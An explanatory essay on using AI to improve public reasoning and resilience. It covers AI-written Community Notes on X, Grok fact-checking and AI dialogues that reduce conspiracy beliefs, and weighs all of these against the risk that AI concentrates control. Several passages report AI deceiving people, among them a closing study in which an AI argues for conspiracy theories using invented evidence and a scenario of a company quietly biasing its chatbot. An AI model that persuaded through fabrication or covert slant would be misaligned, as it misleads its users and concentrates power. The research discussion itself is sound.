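# Using AI to improve public reasoning and defend society, weighed against the risks of concentrated control

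## What is proposed and what it is meant to protect

People already use artificial intelligence (AI) to write fact-checks, argue with others about false beliefs, forecast events, mediate public discussions and find flaws in software. Researchers also propose using it against pandemics. Some of these uses concern what a society believes, and others concern how well it withstands attack. Their advocates tend to defend them together because they expect AI to bring rapid change and new dangers, and they want societies to see the dangers coming and survive them. The main objection to all these uses is that a handful of companies build the strongest AI systems, and whoever runs a tool that millions of people consult about what is true, or depend on for their safety, gains power over those people.

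### The terms

*Public epistemics* is how well a society as a whole finds out what is true and acts on it. Suppose a town's tap water begins to taste of metal. A laboratory has to test it, the local paper has to report the result correctly, residents have to believe the report about as much as it deserves, and the council has to replace the pipe. If any one of these steps fails, the town goes on drinking bad water, however clever its inhabitants. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), argues that societies do this worse than their technology allows, because political and self-serving incentives distort what people believe. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

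*Resilience* is a society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks and disasters. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide it into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. In the case of a house fire, sound wiring makes a fire less likely, a closed door slows it, insurance pays for rebuilding, and the family then keeps the heater away from the curtains. A weakness in one system can limit how well another recovers. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports resumed work fairly quickly, but flights stayed late because airline staff could not reach the airports by road or rail. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against harms from AI, so the case for them rests mostly on older disasters. Interest in these measures is growing nonetheless,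 because prevention does not stop every harm. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, made resilience a separate research area after a rise in misuse and malfunctions.

*Concentration risk* is the danger that a few people or organisations gain lasting, unchecked power by controlling AI. It resembles a town in which one family owns the newspaper, the bank and the security firm. The family may be decent, but if it were not, nobody could do much about it. In the extreme case, an AI-enabled coup, a small group uses AI to take over a state. A company could also gain power by quietly biasing its chatbot's answers, which requires no violence and may leave no trace.

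A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label when enough better ones appear. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers, anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model can refuse users' requests or change the model, but people who download open weights can modify them and keep them indefinitely. This lets people with little money adapt a model to their own language, and lets a hospital keep its records on its own machines. It also lets users remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once it is released. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If that gap holds, defenders who gain a new capability from a frontier model have about a year at most before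 attackers can run a comparable model without supervision.

The *offence-defence balance* describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, at equal effort. If a £20 bolt cutter opens a £100 bicycle lock in ten seconds, the balance favours thieves. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) expresses the balance as what each side must invest to win, and draws on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on computer security. They found that as both sides spend more, extra spending tends to help the attacker at first and the defender later. If an attacker and a defender each briefly search a program with a fixed number of flaws, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker needs only one. If both search exhaustively, they find the same flaws, and the defender can repair them. Cheap AI labour might move software towards exhaustive searching, which is a reason for optimism,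 but only where defenders make the effort, since a clinic that never installs the repairs gains nothing. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four effects of AI on cyber conflict and finds no single answer for the field as a whole.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

If some technologies favour attackers and others favour defenders, the order in which they arrive matters. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) start from climate policy, where governments have tried to bring clean energy forward so that it displaces dirty energy sooner. They propose doing the same for other risks by considering a whole portfolio of technologies and changing the relative timing of new ones to reduce a specific danger. *Differential technology development* means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous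 ones. Nielsen (2024) traces the phrase to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

A protective technology can work in three ways, as coal power illustrates. Carbon capture is a safety technology because it modifies the power station itself. A sea wall is a defensive technology because it reduces the damage without changing the power station. Solar power is a substitute because it supplies the same electricity at less risk. The boundaries between these categories are loose. *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter by Sandberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, classes seat belts as defensive, though they could as easily be called a modification of the car.

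Banning dangerous technologies outright looks unpromising, judging by Sandberg's survey of past bans. A 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has largely held, but American attempts in the same decade to limit the spread of strong encryption failed because code is so easy to carry. Bans tend to work where a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it and one authority decides, and to fail where it is cheap, widely wanted and in many hands. AI doesn't fit neatly into either group, because training a frontier model takes data centres that are hard to hide, but copying an open-weight model takes only a hard disk.

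Restraint is also more likely to fail as the number of actors grows. Suppose fifty well-meaning laboratories could each release something harmful, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that the same logic helps a protective technology, since one funder is enough even if forty-nine others overlook it. Early support can also compound. The price of solar modules fell by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total shipped, so ten doublings bring it down to roughly a tenth, and early buyers help everyone else get lower prices sooner.

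This approach requires people to tell in advance which technologies will be dangerous and which protective, and to have some influence over when they are developed. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, and history supports no stronger claim. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no reason to suppress Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, but American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Foresight is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature, as with the destructiveness of nuclear weapons, or when a protective technology acts directly on a known problem. For example, engineers are already building encryption that quantum computers could not break, before any quantum computer can break current encryption. AI is a general-purpose technology, and Sandberg considers such technologies the hard case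 because their effects are mixed and difficult to predict.

### Sorting the applications of AI

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt leave open whether AI as a whole is protective and sort its applications instead. They are concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) places the idea within differential technology development and close to d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's programme of accelerating technologies that defend people without centralising power.

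They see three promising clusters of applications. Epistemic applications, such as forecasting tools, fact-checkers and aids to moral philosophy, help people see what is coming and what they might do about it. Coordination-enabling applications help parties reach and keep agreements that would benefit them all. For example, an AI negotiator could hear each side's true limits in confidence, and an AI arms inspector could confirm compliance without leaking what it saw. Risk-targeted applications address specific dangers. Examples are automated AI safety research, stronger information security, and screening that stops malicious buyers from synthesising a pandemic virus.

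Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not expect to move any of these forward by decades. They think the speed-up may be a few weeks or months for commercially attractive tools, and many months or even years for neglected ones. These are untested judgements. They argue that a small gain can be enough if it changes which technology arrives first. If a new means of attack arrives in twelve months and the defence against it in fourteen, a three-month acceleration puts the defence first. If the defence is three years behind, the same acceleration shortens the period of exposure but changes little else. The value of a speed-up therefore depends heavily on where it is applied, and people seldom know the arrival dates in advance.

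There are four main ways to get one:

- Collect the data that an application needs for training, and build tests that score how well it does its task. Developers tend to improve what they can measure. A tool that warns decision-makers of blunders, for example, might need a large collection of past blunders.
- Build scaffolding, the software around a model that breaks a task into steps and gives the model tools. A later model may make the scaffolding obsolete, but it may have served through a critical period.
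- Persuade those who control computing power to spend it on protective work. As AI takes over more research, this choice will increasingly decide which fields advance.
- Remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, such as a bad interface, a lack of privacy, or an institution that is not ready to adopt the tool.

The appeal to those who control computing power is somewhat uncomfortable because it relies on the same companies and governments whose power is at issue.

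Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt grant that the market may supply useful tools anyway and swamp the effect of a deliberate push. They advise working where commercial incentives are weak or where progress depends on slow human or biological experiments. A more serious worry is that work on any AI application speeds up AI in general, which leaves less time to prepare for its dangers. Their answer depends on the application. A negotiation tool is peripheral to AI research. It might add to the general excitement and attract investment, but it might also draw talented people away from more central work, and they expect the net effect to be very small. Automated research is different because progress in one field can spill over into others. There they would weigh the benefit of having the application earlier against the better preparation that a delay would have allowed. This answers the worry for peripheral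 tools, but for automated safety research, perhaps the most important item on their list, it leaves readers to judge how much each consideration should count.

They also prefer speeding up good applications to slowing down bad ones. They argue that almost everyone can support a useful tool, whereas delay provokes opposition, and that a developer who holds back may only leave the gains to someone else.

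### Five tools and the case for honesty

The most concrete proposals for the epistemic cluster are in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), which describes five tools that developers could build with near-term AI:

- *Context notes everywhere.* On the social network X, users can attach a correcting note to a post, and the note appears to everyone once people across the political spectrum find it helpful. AI would write such notes for the whole internet, and a second system would predict which ones a broad range of readers would accept, so that they could appear before a falsehood spreads.
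- *Rhetoric highlighting.* A layer over any text would underline loaded language, selective quotation and citations that do not support the claim. Writers could use it on their own drafts, much as they use a spelling checker.
- *Reliability tracking.* AI would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, check each against sources and later events, and publish a record for each type.
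- *Tests of an AI's honesty.* Evaluators would, for instance, ask a model the same question twice and swap only the company or ideology involved, to see whether it favours its maker. They would also check its probabilities: things it calls 70 per cent likely should happen about 70 per cent of the time.
- *Provenance tracing.* A reader could open any claim and follow it back through its citations to the original data, with a reliability score at each link.

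Forethought thinks most of this is technically within reach, though its rough costings (at 2025 prices) suggest some limits. A note on a short post might cost between one and ten cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. Highlighting rhetoric in one person's hour of reading would take three million tokens (word fragments), assuming 30 pages of 20 sentences, five calls to a model per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call. That would cost at least a dollar and possibly hundreds. Assessing a text once and showing everyone the result is far cheaper, which favours a single shared assessor. Errors also accumulate in provenance tracing. A system that gets each link right 95 per cent of the time gets a whole chain of ten right only about 60 per cent of the time.

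Forethought's larger claim is that the tools could weaken the incentive to lie. It compares honesty with corruption, which can be rare or widespread in a society and tends to stay that way. A speaker benefits from lying as long as the gain exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the harm exposure would do them. Exposure does little harm where most people lie, because nobody is shocked, but it can end a career where few people do. Both conditions therefore sustain themselves. Tools that make exposure easy and likely could move a society from widespread lying to a state in which "honesty is generally the best policy". Most of the benefit would then reach people who never use the tools, because speakers would lie less in the first place.

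This mechanism is coherent but so far a conjecture. It depends on audiences punishing exposed liars, and they often forgive their own side. It also depends on wide adoption, although Forethought concedes that most people will not care enough to seek out such tools. It proposes building them into the platforms and browsers people already use, or supplying them to experts on whom others rely. Unreliable speakers will have a strong incentive to discredit the ratings and may set up rival ones. Forethought also says that AI could make matters much worse.

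### Two questions for every proposal

One test of a proposed tool is whether it helps truth and defence more than falsehood and attack. For persuasion, Finnveden proposes that an AI's ability to convince people of true things should be high relative to its ability to convince them of anything at all. A system that is equally persuasive whether or not its claims are true would fail. The same test applies to security, where a program that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that even research meant to strengthen defences may strengthen attackers.

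The benefit of an AI tool can depend on whether its controller can be trusted. A fact-checker run by one company, with methods nobody outside can inspect, protects its readers only as long as the company wants it to. Finnveden feared, in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), that with sufficiently persuasive AI, people's beliefs would depend less on what is true and more on what the AI's controllers want them to believe. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say some of their own coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power. Finnveden suggests that AI companies, governments and opposition parties should get strong epistemic tools at about the same time, so that each can check the others.

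A proposal can help defend society against attackers but concentrate control, or do the reverse, and reducing one risk can increase the other. For example, if a company publishes the weights of a model that finds software flaws, defenders no longer have to trust the company, but attackers get the model too. Keeping the weights private and serving only approved defenders makes things harder for attackers, but it lets the company decide who is approved.

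## Fact-checks and context notes written by AI

Forethought's idea of attaching context notes to the whole internet builds on Community Notes, which X began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar schemes. Volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them. AI programs have also written notes since September 2025, and by June 2026 they wrote more than half of the notes X displayed.

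### From a flagged post to a displayed note

Suppose a post uses a three-year-old photograph of a flooded airport and says the flood happened this morning. A reader who doubts it can request a note. A volunteer contributor then marks the post as potentially misleading and writes a sentence or two with a link to the original photograph. At first only other contributors see the note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. A note usually needs at least ten ratings to become a Helpful note, which X shows to everyone beneath the post, and at least five to be rejected. Most notes get no verdict and stay in a queue labelled "needs more ratings".

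Under a simple majority vote, whichever side had more volunteers would win. X uses a *bridging algorithm* instead, a scoring rule that rewards notes approved by people who usually disagree. It tries to predict every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The rater factor is a position on a scale that the algorithm infers from which raters tend to agree with each other. The algorithm is given no information about politics, but Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, report that the scale closely follows political leaning, with negative numbers on the left and positive ones on the right. The note factor measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale. The note term is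 the approval that remains after accounting for generosity and shared politics, and X displays a note only if this term exceeds a threshold.

In an invented example, the overall mean is 0.3, the threshold is 0.4, and each rater is at either −1 or +1 and has a rater term of zero. Two notes each get 100 ratings, 80 per cent of them approving.

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Note factor | Note term | Result |
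|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan favourite | 0 of 20 approve | 80 of 80 approve | 0.5 | 0.2 | Fails |
| Note liked by both sides | 40 of 50 approve | 40 of 50 approve | 0 | 0.5 | Passes |

For the partisan favourite, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the right and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for raters on the left, which fits the ratings exactly. Another thousand approvals from the right would leave the note term at 0.2.

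The algorithm measures agreement rather than accuracy, so it will reject a correct note that one side resents and could approve a mistake that both sides share. The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, cites a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that rated 97 per cent of them entirely accurate. That study was published before AI writers joined.

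Displayed notes slow the spread of misleading posts. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared, and another in which spread fell by 62 per cent on average and the odds of the author deleting the post roughly doubled. But a note doesn't undo earlier reposts. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by Purnell (2026) for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that notes that get a verdict typically get it after about six hours. Writing notes faster could therefore do some good even if the notes were no better.

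### How an AI writer gets in

X's interface for AI writers sends a developer's program a list of posts that users have questioned. The program writes and submits notes, which raters see labelled as AI-generated. Before raters see any of its notes, the program must pass a test on its 50 most recent ones. At least 95 per cent must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98 per cent free of harassment and abuse. A second classifier, trained on past ratings, scores whether each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30 per cent of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30 per cent may score as low as the weakest twentieth. Of the 65 accounts that had started the process when Miller and colleagues wrote, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

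After that, X sets a writer's daily limit by its hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its rejected notes, divided by its total. A hit rate of 5 per cent allows 15 notes a day, 10 per cent allows 50, 15 per cent allows 200, and 20 per cent allows the maximum of 500. By a similar count, human notes average 10.4 per cent Helpful and 9.0 per cent rejected. That hit rate of 1.4 per cent would leave an AI writer with the minimum of five notes a day. If raters reject eight of a writer's last ten decided notes, its limit drops to two.

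Writers with good records also get longer lists of posts. New AI writers get the shortest list, which has about 430 posts a day that several users have explicitly asked about. They start late because the typical post on that list is already ten hours old. The longest list has about 24,400 posts a day, and its typical post is three hours old. Some posts are on it because a single user asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether they were true.

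### Whether AI notes are better

Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence. A second filtered out about a third of the posts as not worth a note and wrote notes for the rest. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare the program's 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

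Raters preferred the AI notes to human notes. Li and Bakker describe this advantage as holding across the political spectrum, but it was much smaller on the right. On the scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored 0.098 higher among raters in the political centre, 0.095 higher on the left and 0.012 higher on the right. Raters more often credited AI notes with good sources and less often called them argumentative or biased. The program did best on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

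Yet X displayed only 13.1 per cent of the AI notes, against 18.0 per cent of the human ones. The most likely reason is timing. On posts that had both kinds, two thirds of the human notes came first, and human notes collected a median of 51 ratings against 22 for AI notes. The algorithm pulls every note's term towards zero with a fixed force, and only ratings can pull it away, so a well-liked note scores lower if it has few ratings. Suppose the force has the same effect as ten extra ratings that are exactly average. A note whose real raters would put its term at 0.5 then scores 0.34 with 22 ratings (0.5 × 22/32) and 0.42 with 51 (0.5 × 51/61). With a threshold of 0.4, only the second appears, although raters liked both equally.

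To remove the head start, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. AI notes were also displayed more often, at 2.4 per cent against 1.9, but a difference that small could be due to chance. Both rates are very low because the method discards most of the ratings. The study is good evidence that raters like AI notes somewhat better, but it doesn't settle whether X would display more of them if neither kind had a head start.

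Purnell counted all 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and late March 2026 and found that X displayed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human ones. The gap may partly reflect which posts each group writes about. AI writers see only posts that users have already questioned, while people can write on any post, including cryptocurrency spam and obscure posts that hardly anyone will rate. The human rate in Purnell's count is half the human rate in Li and Bakker's study, where people were writing about posts that an AI writer had also chosen.

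One of X's rules also widens the gap. About 18 per cent of the human notes say that a post is *not* misleading, and X never displays such notes. Wack and Warren (2026) confirmed this in *Fact-check?* by reading the scoring code. Leaving those notes out raises the human rate to about 11 per cent. Much of the remaining lead probably comes from which posts the AI writers work on, so the "twice the human rate" figure is weak evidence of who writes the better note on a given post.

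Both studies found that AI sometimes writes notes on posts that don't need them. Raters give this reason about half the time when they mark an AI note unhelpful, and less often when they mark a human note unhelpful. One AI note correctly traced the origin of a meme character, but the post was only a joke. Another correctly said that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there, not anyone's location. Purnell estimates that volunteers, whose time is the system's scarcest resource, spent about 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary.

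### The Community Writer and collaborative notes

The largest AI writer is X's own *Community Writer*, which Miller and colleagues at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, described in September 2026. It uses the same public interface as outside developers and is subject to the same test and quotas. A small model first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a Helpful note and drops most of the others. Two Grok models, one with extra training on Community Notes data, then research each remaining post and draft up to three notes for it. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike, that repeat recent failures, or whose sources do not match the picture in the post. After submission, another program checks the ratings every minute and withdraws notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

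In four weeks of June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of Helpful notes, while using 22 per cent of all ratings. Its share of ratings was low partly because its withdrawn notes stopped collecting them. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, the Community Writer proposed its note first 60 per cent of the time. From September 2025 to September 2026 the daily number of Helpful notes from all writers, human and AI, grew by 86 per cent.

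These are large gains in speed and volume, but every part of the system is designed to win approval. Miller and colleagues measure ratings, speed and reach, but not the notes' accuracy. A writer that skips posts unlikely to earn a Helpful note will also tend to skip disputes on which the two sides cannot agree, where a correction may matter most.

It is harder to tell whether AI notes add to human effort or replace it. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42 per cent had only AI notes and 30 per cent only human ones. Miller and colleagues attribute the first figure to people seeing a good AI note and feeling no need to write another, but it could also reflect fewer people looking for posts that needed notes. In early 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings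 on Community Notes all fell short of their earlier trend in the three months after Grok joined X in March 2025. The arrival of AI note writers did not produce a similar drop at first. In Purnell's data, people wrote about 60,000 to 70,000 notes in every full month from September 2025 to February 2026.

Since February 2026, X has also let experienced contributors flag a post and have Grok draft a *collaborative note*. Raters score the draft and suggest changes, and Grok may revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes written by early May. Final versions scored higher than first drafts. Grok adopted 38 per cent of suggestions that criticised a source, but only about 1 per cent of those that expressed a value judgement.

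Even so, only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes became Helpful, compared with 14.1 per cent of other AI notes and 9.0 per cent of human notes. A collaborative note had a median of five raters across all its versions, too few for it to be displayed. Each revision loses the previous version's ratings, and only 41 per cent of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The raters who took part were also more polarised than other raters, which makes agreement harder to reach. About three quarters of the posts involved had no other note, so the few collaborative notes that succeed may cover posts that other note writers missed.

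### Who controls the notes

Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible Community Notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. He objected that a project meant to broaden the range of voices had passed to "a handful of anonymous bots" and the hobbyists and researchers who run them. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of Community Notes, replied that the growing number of AI notes shows that people value them. X also says that human raters decide which notes appear, and that anyone can inspect the code and the data.

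Miller and colleagues have since disclosed that the Community Writer runs several accounts. Because it wrote 52 per cent of Helpful notes the following month, many of the eight bots probably belonged to X. This eases the worry about unknown hobbyists but raises another, because one company now writes most of the displayed notes with its own models and also sets the quotas, compiles the lists of posts and makes the display rules.

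For any single note, X's defence is fairly strong. A visibly slanted note would lose the support of raters on one side and fail, whoever wrote it. The system is also open to outside study. De and colleagues reran X's scoring program on the entire history of Community Notes, and Wack and Warren found the exact setting in the code that keeps confirmations off the site.

The defence is weaker against bias in which posts get notes. An operator could write 500 accurate notes a day and put 400 of them on posts by supporters of one party. Each note would deserve to pass, and raters who judge one note at a time would never see the imbalance. X limits an operator's choice of posts by building its lists from users' requests, but the operator can still choose among thousands of posts a day. A researcher could later find the imbalance in the public data but would struggle to prove bias, since one party's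 supporters might really have been posting more falsehoods at the time.

Raters can also approve only notes that somebody has proposed, and there are too few raters. In June 2026, 54 per cent of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. Some human contributors already rely on the AI they are supposed to check. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6 per cent of human notes cited Grok as a source. Miller and colleagues list the prompts and much of the training code among the things they released, but not the weights of the Grok models that write the notes, so outsiders cannot examine how the extra training changed the models' judgement.

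### Asking a chatbot instead

Many people who doubt a post reply to it, tag Grok and ask, "is this true?" Wack and Warren collected 47,899 such queries from January and February 2026. Grok typically answered in about a minute, without needing raters to approve its answer first. Only 3.3 per cent of the questioned posts ever displayed a Community Note, and those notes typically appeared more than seven hours after the first question.

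The largest study of these requests, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), collected 1,671,841 of them in English from February to September 2025. The requests went to Grok and to a rival bot from Perplexity, an AI search company. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 per cent of the time. In a later version of the study with 188 posts, which Wack and Warren cite, Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 per cent of the time. A 2025 model therefore came close to the level of agreement among experts, but that level is low. The answer also depended on which bot a user asked. The two bots agreed on 52.6 per cent of the posts that both had judged, and on 13.6 per cent one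 rated the post true and the other rated it false.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found a worse result with an earlier generation of AI. The model correctly identified 90 per cent of false headlines, but its verdicts did not make readers significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. Readers believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain. Because readers believe the errors as well as the corrections, a small error rate can cancel much of the benefit.

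The effect on beliefs can also depend on politics. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were also much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. If each party comes to trust only its own bot, the two may no longer have a fact-checker they both accept. For now, the bots do not simply favor their users' side, since both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, also found that a perceived political match between reader and model did not change the effect of its fact-checks on false headlines, which is some evidence against a general rule that people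 heed only an AI from their own side.

Chatbots are least reliable on breaking news, when people may need them most. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict and found Grok inconsistent, especially about AI-generated images and video. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT on claims just before publishing its own verdicts on them. Some of the models said footage came from Iran or Israel when it did not, and one accepted a fake council poster as official.

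Part of the trouble seems to be the evidence the models find. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checkers at PolitiFact had already rated. Giving the models curated evidence helped most. AI note writers also depend on the evidence they find, and Purnell found them citing Reuters, the BBC and professional fact-checkers such as Snopes. If AI fact-checks took audience or income away from the people who do the original checking, the AI fact-checks would get worse too.

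Grok can reassure readers who wrongly doubt a true post, which Community Notes cannot do. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but X's rule kept all of them hidden. Of the questioned posts that Grok called either true or false, it judged 51.4 per cent to be true, so people on X doubt true posts about as often as false ones. These are Grok's own verdicts, but when Wack and Warren gave Perplexity a subset of the posts, it agreed with about four in five of them. Readers often have to take Grok's answers on trust, as only 30 per cent named a source or gave a link.

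The power this gives Grok depends on how many people see its answers. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that a typical reply reached a small audience and that 77 per cent of users had called on Grok only once. A Helpful note, by contrast, appears to everyone who sees the post. But Grok's small audiences add up across millions of questions, and its owner can change the answers to all of them at once without consulting raters.

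## Conversations that correct or mislead

A fact-check usually deals with one claim, but people who believe a conspiracy theory tend to have many reasons for it, which may differ from person to person. A general correction can easily miss the reasons that matter to a given believer. Earlier attempts to change believers' minds had small effects, and many psychologists concluded that people hold such theories to satisfy a need for certainty or a sense of control, and therefore dismiss evidence. Chatbots made it possible to test that conclusion because they can respond to each person's own reasons.

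### A debunking conversation

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talked with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Each participant described a theory and the evidence for it. The model summarized this in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes. From the start, the model received the participant's reasons and rating, along with instructions to argue against the theory. Someone who thought NASA staged the Moon landing because the flag seems to wave, for example, might learn that a rod along the top edge held it out. Finally, the participant rated the same sentence again. A control group talked to the model about a neutral topic, such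 as cats and dogs.

Belief fell by about 20 per cent among people who discussed their conspiracy theory with the model, and by 1 to 3 per cent in the control group. It had not risen again two months later. Most believers became less sure of their theory without abandoning it. In the first of two experiments, 27 per cent ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The effect was smaller, about 6 points instead of 17, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret drug experiments. The conversations did not lower belief in those, although the group was too small to prove much.

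The method can also work while a theory is still forming. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 American adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attempt was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Talking to the model reduced these beliefs more than reading a fact sheet did. After a second attempt two months later, people who had talked to the model were half as likely as others to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. The model had encouraged caution and critical thinking as well as supplying facts, which makes sense when few facts are known.

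### What does the persuading

The effect could come from the evidence, or from the model's politeness, long answers or reputation for neutrality. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these features one at a time. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points. It fell by a similar amount when the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, told the AI to inform rather than persuade, or roughly halved the length of its answers. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The AI then relied on analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. Each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of 6 or 7 points, more than half the effect, so warmth and apparent neutrality may still contribute.

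In a second experiment, which used a newer model, GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, compared with 1.4 in a control group. A single message that answered the believer's own reasons achieved about 79 per cent of the effect, though the true figure could be anywhere from 58 to 100 per cent. A fact-checking service could therefore achieve much of the benefit with one reply that addresses a person's reasons. A human could in principle write that reply, but few people have the facts about every theory readily available.

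Two studies tested whether AI persuades people differently when they think they are talking to a human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", which implied a human. The same model wrote all the messages, and the label made no detectable difference, though only 45 per cent of the "expert" group clearly believed the expert was a person. By contrast, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by 7 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a human. The second figure excludes 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, and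 who may have been harder to persuade. Neither study supports the idea that people change their minds because they defer to a machine, and on health, the AI label may make the conversation less persuasive.

Ballot and colleagues traced much of the difference to participants seeing the supposed human as less biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested the effect of perceived bias. Their 2,144 American participants each held an economic misconception, for instance that tax cuts pay for themselves. A conversation with GPT-4.1 lowered agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among participants who first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, and they argued back more. Although most of the correction survived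 the warning, a politician whom such tools embarrass can make them less persuasive by calling them partisan, whether or not the charge is true.

### The same method in reverse

If evidence is the main thing that persuades people, a model might persuade them just as well with false or misleading evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. In every experiment except the third, the AI was allowed to invent evidence.

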